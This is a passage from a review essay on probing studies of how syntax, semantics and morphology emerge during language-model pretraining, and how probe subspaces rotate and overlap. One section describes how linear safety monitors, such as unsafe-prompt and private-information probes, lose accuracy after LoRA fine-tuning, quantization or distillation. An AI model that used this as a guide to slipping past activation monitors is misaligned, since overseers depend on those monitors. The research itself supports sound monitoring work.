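The PolyPythias results leave open whether tasks emerge in some order between 2 and 20 billion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines this range using 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, as in Pythia.

The tasks use pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two, or in word order. For each layer, a linear probe predicts which side of the pair a sentence belongs to from the average of its hidden states. The onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%. The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the language model and whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

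| Probe | Example of a contrast | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | lied "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

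Sentiment becomes decodable about 8 billion tokens before grammaticality, which contradicts the usual claim that syntax comes first. The onsets follow the third column exactly, with the probe succeeding earlier on tasks where the vocabulary reveals more of the answer. To classify the sentiment of a sentence about food, the probe only needs to detect one adjective. The two sentences in a syntax pair often contain the same words, so the probe depends on what the model's layers have computed from word order.

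Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that onset order tracks how easily single words separate the data. The fixed 70% threshold also exaggerates the gap between sentiment and syntax. If both probes start near 50%, reaching 70% takes about 42% of the total gain for sentiment but 73% for syntax. The order would probably hold under a different rule, since sentiment rises sharply and syntax only gradually. However, the sentiment and syntax curves each come from a single train-test split. Across four splits, the onset for moral meaning in context ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000, so its place just ahead of syntax is uncertain.

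The two moral probes make a better comparison because both concern moral meaning. The one whose labels depend more on context has a later onset than the one that separates moral from neutral vocabulary. To check that the later probe doesn't just memorise words such as "humiliate", Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. Its accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to about 82% by step 9,000, compared with about 60% for a classifier using words alone. The model had therefore begun to encode moral meaning that depends on context.

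This supports the view that the amount of context a task needs predicts the order better than whether the task is syntactic or semantic. It also explains an apparent conflict with BERT, where sentiment was among the tasks with late gains. The BERT probe had to label every token in a film-review sentence with the sentiment of the whole sentence, which is harder than telling "excellent" from "terrible" in otherwise identical sentences.

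### Word endings in models of up to 12 billion parameters

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, both at least 60 times the size of BERT-Base. They used probes to recover each word's base form (the lexeme) and its inflection in separate tasks. For "walked", the lexeme is "walk" and the inflection is past tense.

Inflection was already highly decodable at the earliest checkpoints tested, and its selectivity came close to its final value within the first few checkpoints. Lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and then tended to decline. Lexeme selectivity slowly increased over the same period, so the control score must have fallen faster than accuracy. The decline in accuracy suggests that word identity became harder to decode as the hidden states took in more context.

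Lexeme selectivity stayed close to zero in the finished models, but they may still contain information about lexemes. The control task gives each word form a random label, and a word form nearly always determines the lexeme as well. A probe can therefore solve both tasks by memorising word forms, which leaves little room for its scores to differ. Li and Subramani also point out that predicting lexemes and predicting inflections differ in difficulty, because there are far more lexemes than inflections.

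Inflection was readable from most layers of finished models in all six languages tested, with somewhat lower scores in Turkish. The Pythia and OLMo checkpoints were probed only in English, so inflection may not emerge as early in languages with richer systems of word endings.

Morphology also emerged early in a study of even larger models. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with OLMo 3 7B. Instead of training probes, they compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the probability of correct forms began to rise by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By the end of training, the models gave the correct form at least 30 times the probability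 of the incorrect one.

The first of these dates corresponds to only about 48 steps, well before probe scores rise in PolyPythias. A rising probability for "books" at that point may mainly reflect the model learning which words are common. The levelling-off is better evidence that the model has learned morphology, because by then it gives the correct forms a higher probability than the incorrect ones.

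Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that morphology matures before semantics, but they measure semantics differently, by the similarity between a word's vector at each checkpoint and its vector at the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this similarity levels off only after 100 billion tokens. However, a vector can keep turning without any change in what the model represents about the word's meaning, especially if the other vectors turn with it. The similarity is also highest at the end of the run by definition.

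The plateau may also depend on the training schedule. OLMo 3 reaches it at about 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as much text as Pythia, but both models reach it about a third of the way through training. If the plateau marked when a model has learned what words mean, we would expect the two models to need more similar amounts of text. The results therefore support the view that models learn morphology early, but don't establish that they learn semantics late.

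*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows individual features instead of labelled tasks. In Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, it reports a progression within grammar, from features for particular words and word endings to more abstract grammatical features.

### The form and meaning of "let alone"

Comparisons between syntax and semantics usually involve different words and texts. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested models on the form and the meaning of the same expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". They measured the probabilities that models give to sentences and didn't probe hidden states.

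The meaning test gives the model a sentence such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and scores two continuations, one stating that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one and the other that it is harder. A model that has learned facts about rocks will give "easier" a higher probability whatever came before, so the researchers repeat the test with "or" in place of "let alone". The model passes if the ratio of the probability of "easier" to that of "harder" is higher after "let alone" than after "or", for example eight to one rather than four to one.

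A more difficult version swaps the sizes, giving "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". This implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift, so "let alone" should now shift the model towards "harder", against what it has learned about the world.

The form test makes changes that leave a sentence grammatical with an ordinary conjunction but not with "let alone". One such change removes the negation. "I could lift a tiny rock, and a huge one" is fine, but "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is not. The model passes if the change lowers the probability of the "let alone" sentence more than that of the sentence with the ordinary conjunction.

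Scivetti and colleagues applied both tests to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The form score peaked much earlier than the meaning score. Accuracy on BLiMP, a general test of grammar, had also levelled off well before the meaning score rose above chance. By the end of training, the model scored about 96% on both form and meaning.

Gains in learning the meaning of "let alone" from one checkpoint to the next had almost no correlation with gains in form, but a moderate correlation (0.48) with gains on questions about physical relations. Learning the meaning may therefore depend on knowledge of the world, though the researchers stress that a correlation can't establish this.

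They also followed a 400-million-parameter masked model and a 1-billion-parameter next-token model from the Ettin suite. The results were broadly similar but much noisier. Both models had early spikes on the plausible sentences without matching gains on the implausible ones, which suggests that they relied on world knowledge before they learned the expression's own meaning. Ettin's checkpoints, at 8 to 9 billion tokens apart, are too widely spaced to show how form emerges.

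Every occurrence of "let alone" in the training text is an example of both its form and its meaning, so frequency can't explain why the meaning was learned later. Difficulty might explain it, because the form test involves one sentence, while the meaning test requires the model to connect two sentences and place objects on a scale. Scivetti and colleagues note that the tests are inherently different and draw on different parts of the grammar.

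The late date for meaning also does not show when the information became decodable. A probe might be able to read the relation between the two rocks from the hidden states before the model uses it to choose a continuation. To find out, researchers would have to train probes on the same sentences and checkpoints.

### Learning within and between languages

The main study of a multilingual model predates most of this work. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained XLM-R, a masked model with 270 million parameters that learns from text in 100 languages. They saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps and trained linear probes on the final layer for part of speech, natural language inference and two dependency tasks. Arc prediction tests whether two words are linked in the syntax tree, and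 arc classification tests which relation links them.

Each probe was first trained and tested in a single language, and a skill counted as learned at the step where its probe reached 98% of its best score. Arc prediction reached this level by step 20,000 in all 44 languages tested. Inference took more than 100,000 steps in most of the 15 languages tested for it. Of the 13 languages with data for every task, 12 followed the same order: part of speech and arc prediction close together, then arc classification, then inference.

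This looks like syntax before semantics, but the late date for inference is uncertain. The best inference scores were only 54–63%, compared with 33% for guessing. If the best score is 60%, the threshold of 98% of that score is only 1.2 points lower, so small random variation could move the date by several checkpoints. The first checkpoint was at step 5,000, when BERT was already in its steep phase, so the study can't show which skill began to emerge first.

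The researchers then trained a probe on one language and tested it on another. A probe trained on Japanese can label English only if the model encodes the relevant information in similar directions for both languages. This transfer took much longer to develop.

| Task | Average step at which transfer reached 98% of its best score |
|---|---|
| Arc prediction | 115,000 |
| Part of speech | 200,000 |
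| Arc classification | 209,000 |
| Inference | 274,000 |

On average, transfer between languages develops in roughly the same order as learning within a language, but language pairs differ widely. Only about 21% of the pairs that shared all four tasks followed the expected order. On the three syntactic tasks, transfer developed sooner between languages with similar syntax, but for inference, language similarity made almost no difference to the timing. An order established in English therefore may not describe how a multilingual model comes to share information between languages.

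The final checkpoint was often worse than an earlier one, both within a language and in transfer between languages. Different languages lost the most on different tasks, so the problem wasn't confined to languages with little training text. Meanwhile, the model's predictions of masked text kept improving in every language. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the languages compete for the model's limited capacity.

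Some of the information that seemed lost had moved to lower layers. For arc classification within a language, the best inner layer scored on average 7.6 points higher than the final layer, so probing only the final layer would overstate how much the model had forgotten.

The table compares these results with those for BERT.

| Study | Models followed through training | Measure | Order found |
|---|---|---|---|
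| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | BERT-Base (masked) | probes | most tasks rise together but level off at different times |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia, 14 to 410 million (next token) | probes | all seven tasks share one rise |
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo 2 1B (next token) | probes | sentiment before grammaticality |
| Li and Subramani | Pythia-6.9B, OLMo 2 7B (next token) | probes | inflection settles early, while word identity keeps changing |
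| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B (next token) | learned features | words and word endings before abstract grammar |
| Shirin Abkenar and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion; OLMo 3 7B (next token) | output probabilities; similarity to final word vectors | word forms level off before word vectors do |
| Scivetti and colleagues | Pythia-12B, Ettin 1B (next token); Ettin 400M (masked) | sentence probabilities | form before meaning |
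| Blevins and colleagues | XLM-R, 100 languages (masked) | probes | syntax before inference within a language; no consistent order for transfer between specific languages |

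## How subspaces rotate and move between layers after they form

A subspace can keep moving while its probe curve stays flat. A probe refitted at each checkpoint finds the information wherever it lies at that point, so the directions and layers it draws on can change without changing its score.

### Angles between successive checkpoints

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angles between each task's subspaces at consecutive BERT checkpoints. The table shows their results alongside two other changes during training.

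| Steps | Gap between checkpoints (steps) | Learning rate | Angle between successive probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| around 100 | 90 to 100 | about 1% of its peak | particularly large |
| up to 1,000 | 100 | rises to 10% | smaller |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 | rises from 10% to 100% | about 45° |
| 20,000 to 2 million | about 73,000 on average | falls until the end | down to 5–20° |

(The learning rates assume a linear warm-up, and the last gap is the average distance between the official MultiBERTs checkpoints.)

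The part-of-speech score hardly changes after step 10,000, but its subspace keeps turning until the end of training.

Each angle depends on how long the model trained between the two checkpoints being compared, and the checkpoints are very unevenly spaced. The spacing grows from 100 steps to 1,000 at step 1,000, which is also where the angles rise to 45°. Some of that rise, and perhaps most of it, may come from the wider spacing.

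The angles get smaller at the end even though the gaps between checkpoints get longer, so uneven gaps can't explain the fall, and the slowdown must be even greater than the curve shows. Dividing the angles by the number of steps gives a rate of change at least 150 times lower at the end than in the steep phase, though this estimate is crude because successive angles don't simply add up.

The learning rate probably accounts for some of this slowdown, because small updates can't change a network much. But it doesn't explain the earlier part of the curve. The large shift around step 100 happened while the learning rate was still tiny, and between steps 1,000 and 10,000 the angles stayed near 45° even though the learning rate rose tenfold. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also note that the angles don't strictly follow the learning rate schedule.

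The early peak may reflect the probes more than the network. A probe on a nearly untrained network mostly memorises words, and many different sets of directions may work about equally well for this. So two such probes could be far apart even if the network had barely changed.

The same doubt applies to the 45° angles. If a direction really turned by 45° in each of the nine intervals between steps 1,000 and 10,000, it would probably end up about 87° from where it started. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, each turn is likely to be nearly perpendicular to the previous ones, so the cosines multiply, and the cosine of 45° (0.71) to the ninth power is about 0.04. But if the 45° came only from randomness in fitting the probes, the angle between steps 1,000 and 10,000 would also be about 45°. Comparing distant checkpoints would help separate real movement from noise, as would training two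 probes on the same checkpoint.

Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar curve in the PolyPythias runs, where the angles increase until about step 1,000, stay level until step 10,000, and then fall to around 20° by the end. The curves for different model sizes have an average correlation of 0.94. Checkpoint spacing probably contributes to the initial rise here too, because the gaps between Pythia's early checkpoints double each time. From step 1,000 onwards, the suite has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so changes in spacing can't explain the later fall.

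Van der Wal and colleagues observe that the angles roughly follow the learning rate, which peaks around step 2,000 in Pythia and then declines. The match is weaker in BERT, where the learning rate rises until step 10,000. But the angles level off between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in both models, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't determine when subspaces move most. Training with a constant learning rate and comparing probes over equal gaps would test this more cleanly.

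A small angle doesn't always mean that training is going well. In Pythia, probe scores rise during the large early shifts, but in the 14-million-parameter model they fall later in training, when the shifts are small.

### Different seeds and slightly different data

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared subspaces between training runs. Probes for the same task at the same step were consistently more than 80° apart if the runs had different seeds. The angles were only about 60° between their reruns and the official MultiBERTs runs, which share initial weights but not the exact training text.

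For part of speech, the chance level is a mean angle of about 77°, so only the 60° result shows overlap beyond chance. If all 51 principal angles were 60°, the two part-of-speech subspaces would share the equivalent of about 13 dimensions (51 × cos² 60°), compared with about 3 for random subspaces. Runs that start from the same weights evidently keep part of their shared coordinate system for at least 20,000 steps.

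Different seeds have no common coordinates, so the larger angles can't show whether the models represent different things. Other results suggest that the models are quite similar, since the probe scores and the layers the probes draw from differ little between seeds.

A more direct test is to look for a rotation that turns one model's hidden states into the other's. McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tried this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. McCann measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average hidden state, and negative for anything worse.

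An autoencoder trained on one seed had negative explained variance on another. McCann then ran both models on one batch of text and calculated the rotation that best aligned their hidden states. Applying that rotation raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99, within 0.025 of an autoencoder trained on the same seed. The rotations looked random. If this is right, two seeds could encode almost the same information and still have subspaces at chance-level angles to each other.

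The paper also found that about 98% of the dictionary directions from one seed had a reasonably close match in the other seed's dictionary *before* any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the account above, because a random rotation should have moved those directions apart as well. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, so it needs independent replication.

### Movement through the layers

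A subspace can also move up or down through the network. Each BERT probe learns a weight αᵢ for every layer i, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues summarise these weights as the *centre of gravity*:

centre of gravity = 0·α₀ + 1·α₁ + 2·α₂ + … + 12·α₁₂

The weights add up to 1. A probe that puts 0.2 of its weight on layer 2, 0.5 on layer 6 and 0.3 on layer 10 has a centre of gravity of 0.4 + 3 + 3 = 6.4.

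Like the mean angle, the centre of gravity discards information. A probe that weights all 13 layers equally has a centre of gravity of 6, and so does a probe that uses only layer 6. The full set of weights shows the difference.

The centres of gravity in BERT went through three stages:

1. Between steps 100 and 1,000, they dropped into the lower half of the network for every task.
2. From there until about step 10,000, they climbed, while the probe scores rose steeply.
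3. Over the following several hundred thousand steps, the tasks separated, and their positions had stabilised by about step 500,000. Syntactic tasks and simpler semantic ones settled around the middle layers. Topic moved lower, while sentiment and inference moved higher. Question answering also moved up, but less.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret the early drop in the centre of gravity as a sign that context becomes useful in the lower layers first. Initially, the probes rely on the context-free word vectors at layer 0 and on any consistent patterns that the random layers above produce. As the lower layers begin to mix in useful context, the probes use them more. But the centre of gravity only measures how useful the layers are relative to each other, so it would also drop if the first updates made the upper layers worse.

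The separation in the third stage makes sense for most tasks. A few content words can identify a mailing list, so a topic probe needs little context. Inference requires comparing two sentences, which takes more layers. Sentiment and inference scores also improved again late in training, at about the time the probes for these tasks moved to higher layers.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick described a similar ordering in finished models, with simpler linguistic information in lower layers and more complex information in higher ones. In the checkpoints, this ordering develops long after the information becomes decodable. For much of training, the tasks draw on roughly the same layers. A researcher who probes an undertrained model could therefore reach a different conclusion about where it processes syntax and meaning.

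This may be partly because the layers are less distinct early in training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) followed a 14-layer next-token model with 254 million parameters through about 100 billion tokens. They compared its layers using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Nearly all layers were very similar at early checkpoints, and later they split into distinct groups. When layers are nearly interchangeable, weighting one over another does little to improve a probe, so the probe's centre of gravity is less informative.

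The evidence from other models is more limited. In XLM-R, Blevins and colleagues found that some syntactic information moved from the final layer to lower ones, which fits with syntax settling around the middle layers of BERT. But their first checkpoint was at step 5,000, after the point where BERT's initial drop had ended, so their study couldn't show whether XLM-R has one too.

ALBERT is harder to compare with BERT. The decline that Chiang and colleagues saw in ALBERT's layer 8 could reflect movement between layers rather than loss. But ALBERT's layers share weights, so training can't adapt one layer to topic and another to inference. Any specialisation has to come from applying the same layer repeatedly. We might therefore expect tasks to separate less clearly across ALBERT's layers than across BERT's, but a curve for a single layer can't show whether they do.

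### Changes in the whole representation

The angles and the centre of gravity each describe one task at a time, but the hidden space as a whole also changes shape. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) divides pretraining into three phases, which Cheng and colleagues list as warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. The names refer to how the variance of the hidden states is spread across directions.

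One of the two measures they use, RankMe, estimates how many directions are effectively in use. It starts from the share of the total variance, pᵢ, that lies along each principal direction:

effective number of directions = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions have 25% of the variance each, the result is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2, even though the hidden states still vary in four directions. The other measure, spectral decay, is how quickly the variance falls from the direction with the most to the direction with the least.

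In the entropy-seeking phase, the effective number of directions increases and the variance falls off more slowly, so the variance spreads over more of the space. In the compression-seeking phase, both trends reverse and the variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their own model, but the timing and size of these changes differed between layers. They trained each version of the model only once over the full 100 billion tokens.

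Compression alone can't explain why successive subspaces become so similar. It could lower the angles between probes by leaving them fewer dimensions to occupy. But even if all part-of-speech probes used the same 200 of BERT's 768 dimensions late in training, the typical angle between unrelated ones would still be about 60°, far above the 5–20° at the end of BERT's training.

These measures also show that training stretches some directions of the hidden space relative to others during these phases. Rotation alone can't do this, because it leaves the variance along each principal direction unchanged. Rotating an old probe may therefore not be enough to make it work again.

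### How fitted probes age

Refitting a probe at every checkpoint requires labels, and people who monitor a model with probes would like to train one once and keep using it.

We can calculate the loss to expect from a given angle in a simple case, where a two-class probe separates two equal, round clouds of hidden states. If the direction between the clouds turns by an angle θ and the probe stays fixed, the distance between the classes along the probe's direction shrinks to cos θ times its former length, while the spread of each cloud stays the same. The next table applies this rule to angles of the sizes found in BERT. The last column assumes that the probe's threshold still lies midway between the classes.

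| Angle | Separation kept | Accuracy of a probe that started at 97.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| 20° | 94% | 97% |
| 45° | 71% | 92% |
| 60° | 50% | 84% |
| 80° | 17% | 64% |

By this rule, a probe fitted late in training should work almost as well on the next checkpoint, but one fitted during the steep phase could become useless after several checkpoints if the 45° rotations accumulate.

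The rule can underestimate how much separation a probe keeps after a rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) takes probes that detect unsafe prompts in base models and tests them on distilled successors, which learned from another model's outputs. Under the rule, a rotation of 30° should leave 87% of the separation, but the probes kept between 88% and 98% in the four successors, more than expected from their angles. This is probably because some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's direction, where it doesn't affect the scores. Unrelated directions rotated by similar amounts, which suggests that much of the hidden space moved, not just the safety direction.

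Probes may become outdated much faster when the model is still learning. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) froze linear probes and kept training the model, which was probably a small transformer learning from synthetic stories. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes performed close to chance in all three seeds. The information was still in the model, and an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the space, was enough to recover it. Dingeto fitted the map between the old and new models' hidden states, using about 7,000 pairs computed from the same inputs and no labels. It restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases, including those with probes transferred between seeds.

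Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the space along roughly 16 to 64 directions. This fits the finding that training changes the variance of different directions, but the split into rotation and stretching comes from only three pairs of models. Two pairs differed in seed, and only one compared an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same run.

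McCann gives rotation a larger role, reporting that it accounts for differences both between checkpoints of a single run and between seeds. The two results may not conflict, because explained variance depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary the most. A rotation can align those directions well and still misalign the lower-variance directions that a probe relies on.

The evidence from larger models concerns changes made after pretraining. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes for four safety-related tasks on instruction-tuned models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then modified the models without changing the probes. It measured the probes' performance by AUC, which is 1 if a probe ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 if its ranking is random.

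- Storing the weights with fewer bits hardly mattered. The median AUC dropped by 0.006 or less.
- Fine-tuning through small added matrices, a method known as LoRA, lowered the median by about 0.04. In 43% of cases the loss was at least 0.05, and in 14% the probe ended below 0.70.
- Applying LoRA to a model with compressed weights did the most damage, with a loss of at least 0.05 in 54% of cases.

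Losses also varied by task. Probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. As in the smaller models, newly trained probes recovered most of the loss, and realigning the hidden states without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it in a follow-up test. The models therefore seem to retain information that older probes no longer detect reliably.

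Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. Using checkpoints of OLMo 3 and another model, they report that probes fitted at an early checkpoint can predict how well later checkpoints will do on questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. However, their best probes are small transformers, not linear probes. These probes may also succeed partly by recognising hard questions, since a question that is difficult at one checkpoint is likely to be difficult at the next. Recognising hard questions doesn't require any linguistic subspace to stay in place.

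Subspace movement also affects attempts to remove information from a model. One common method finds the directions that encode a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and deletes the part of each hidden state that lies along them. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues warn that this method becomes less effective if the representation shifts during further training. The model can then encode the attribute in directions that the original deletion doesn't cover, so the researcher has to find the subspace again.

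## How the subspaces of different tasks overlap and separate

Deleting one task's subspace can also remove information about other tasks if their subspaces share some of its directions. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured this overlap using the angles between probes for different tasks at the same BERT checkpoint, where all the probes have the same coordinate system.

### Angles between tasks in BERT

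The researchers compared the tasks at the start of training, at the end, and at each power of ten in between. The table gives their descriptions of the overlaps. The last column gives the calculated typical angle between unrelated subspaces of the same sizes.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap in BERT | Classes in the larger task | Chance angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, dependency relations | high | 51 | 75° |
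| Coreference, part of speech | high, at least initially | 51 | 75° |
| Named entities, part of speech | some | 51 | 75° |
| Named entities, semantic tags | some | 69 | 73° |
| Named entities, dependency relations | less | 37 | 77° |
| Topic, semantic tags | some, though topic is more distinct overall | 69 | 73° |
| Inference, question answering | partial | 3 | 86° |

(Named entities have 37 classes because the probe labels the first token of each of the 18 entity types separately from the later ones, with one more label for everything else.)

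Most of this fits what a linguist would expect. A determiner nearly always has the same relation to its noun, so its part of speech largely determines its dependency relation. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the coreference probe relies on syntactic features to find pronouns. A name is usually a noun but can be a subject, an object or a modifier, which may be why the subspace for named entities is closer to the one for part of speech than to the one for dependencies. Later in training, sentiment starts to share directions with inference and question answering.

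The same pattern is already visible at step 0, is clearest between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and is weaker at the end of training. According to the paper's abstract, related tasks share most during the critical phase of learning. But the steep phase is over by step 10,000, so the strongest overlap seems to come after it. The exact step of the peak is unknown because there is only one comparison per power of ten.

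Saphra and Lopez saw something similar in their LSTM's embedding layer, which holds its context-free word vectors. Early in training, this layer closely resembled the embedding layers of all the taggers, whatever they had learned to predict, but the resemblance declined as training continued. Saphra and Lopez infer that the network first learns simple patterns useful for any language task and gradually replaces them with ones better suited to predicting words.

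### Whether overlap means shared information

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret the angles between task subspaces as a measure of how much information two tasks share. On this interpretation, BERT first develops features that serve several tasks and then specialises. But the network has learned nothing at step 0, so the overlap at that point must come from the labels, the words or the probes.

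The number of classes explains only a little of the overlap and separation between tasks. Among the token-labelling tasks, the chance angle varies only between 73° and 77°, which is too little to produce a large contrast. Based on class count, inference and question answering should look far apart because they have very few classes, but they overlap. Topic should also be closer to part of speech than to named entities, yet Müller-Eberstein and colleagues identify named entities and semantic tags as its nearest neighbours.

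Correlated labels are a more serious problem. Suppose one probe predicts whether a word is a proper noun, another predicts whether it is part of a name, and the two labels agree for 90% of words. Suppose the model encodes proper nouns along one direction but encodes nothing that identifies the 10% of words where the labels differ.

Probes for two properties can learn the same direction even if the model encodes only one of them. Suppose a model encodes whether a word is a proper noun, but not whether it is a name. If each label is coded as +1 or −1 and the hidden states have equal variance in every direction, the best direction for a simple linear probe is the average of hidden state times label. The name label matches the proper-noun label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign 10% of the time, so the average for names is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the average for proper nouns. The two vectors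 differ in length but point the same way, so the angle between the subspaces is 0°.

If the model later learns to recognise the exceptions, the name probe will add a new direction and the angle will grow. This growth would mean that the model has learned something new about names, and that the earlier overlap did not reflect shared knowledge. The early closeness of coreference to syntax could be an example, since whether a word is a pronoun is a good first guess at whether it corefers with something.

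This explanation also works at step 0, where the probes mostly memorise words. The part-of-speech and dependency probes can both recognise "the" using similar directions, even though those directions are random. The two tasks use different corpora, so the overlap can't come from shared sentences, but "the" usually has the same labels in both corpora.

The growth in overlap after step 0 is better evidence of learning, though it might partly reflect how the probes work. In an untrained network, many sets of directions serve a probe equally well. As the labels become easier to extract, the number of equally good sets falls, and this alone could bring the subspaces of related tasks closer together. Some of the late separation may similarly arise because the probes come to use different layers.

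Each of these explanations has a control that could test it.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Number of classes | Measure angles between probes trained on random labels, with the same numbers of classes |
| Correlated labels | Sample tokens so that the two tasks' labels are independent, and retrain both probes |
| Correlated labels and memorised words | Give each word type a random pair of labels, drawn with the frequencies of the real pairs |
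| Noise in fitting | Train two probes for the same task on different halves of the data, and use the angle between them as a reference |
| Different layers | Make all probes read the same layer |

The second control can't be applied fully to part of speech and dependencies, because some combinations of their labels hardly ever occur. It would work better for part of speech, named entities and coreference, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed on a single corpus that has all three sets of labels.

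Even an overlap measured with good controls would not show that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier probing work on shared syntax for not verifying that the components it identified affect the model's behaviour. A researcher could test for a shared mechanism by disabling the directions that one task relies on and checking whether the model also gets worse at the other.

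### The encoding probe

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual direction of probing by predicting hidden states from several sets of linguistic features at once. This encoding probe addresses correlated labels directly, because it credits each feature only with what the other features can't explain.

The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Its error is the unexplained variance, the fraction of variation in the hidden states that the features do not predict. The researchers fit the probe with all the features, remove one set of features, fit it again, and record how much the unexplained variance rises.

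In the following invented example, the probe uses syntactic and lexical features.

| Features available | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Both sets | 0.60 |
| Lexical only | 0.64 |
| Syntactic only | 0.75 |
| Neither set (other features only) | 0.90 |

Removing syntax causes a drop of 0.04, which is its unique contribution. The unique contribution of the lexical features is 0.15. Together, the two sets explain 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, which leaves 0.30 − 0.04 − 0.15 = 0.11 that either set could explain. An ordinary syntax probe can use both the 0.04 and the 0.11, but we can't tell from its result how much comes from each.

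Shen and colleagues applied this to a finished BERT model, using about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. Their syntactic features included part of speech, dependency label and depth in the syntax tree. Their lexical features were context-free word vectors from fastText. Removing either set raised the unexplained variance in every layer, and removing the lexical set raised it more. They conclude that correlation with lexical features can't fully account for the syntactic information in BERT.

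The evidence for syntax is a little weaker than this sounds. The syntactic set also contains each word's position in the sentence, which is part of BERT's input, so some of the set's contribution may not come from grammar. The comparison between the two sets is also uncertain because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a richer or larger set of features can explain more variance for that reason alone.

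The encoding probe therefore supplies one of the missing controls, but the study can't show when tasks separate, because it has no training checkpoints and compares syntax with word meaning rather than one labelling task with another. If researchers fitted the same regression to part-of-speech and dependency labels at every checkpoint, they could see whether the shared portion shrinks as the angles grow. The method is observational, so even then it couldn't show that learning one task helps the model learn the other.

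### Scaffolding and gradient starvation

As Saphra and Lopez point out, syntax could serve as scaffolding for learning meaning, or it could slow that learning through gradient starvation.

Their example of starvation comes from image recognition. If researchers artificially brighten the pictures according to their class, a network learns to use brightness and takes longer to learn what the objects look like. This delay occurs because, with the usual loss, the gradient on the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. Once brightness alone raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so only a tenth of the earlier signal remains for learning anything else.

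This form of starvation should be weaker in language modelling, because knowing that the next word is a noun may raise the probability of the right noun only from 0.001 to 0.01, which hardly changes the gradient. The easy feature could still compete with others in other ways, such as by occupying attention heads that the model might otherwise use to track distant words.

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, ran an experiment close to the one Saphra and Lopez propose. They trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on text with either syntactic information or information about which words occur together removed. Removing syntax harmed the models' representations of verbs more than removing co-occurrence information did, and it harmed verbs for mental states, such as "think", more than verbs for physical actions. Representations of nouns depended more on co-occurrence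 information.

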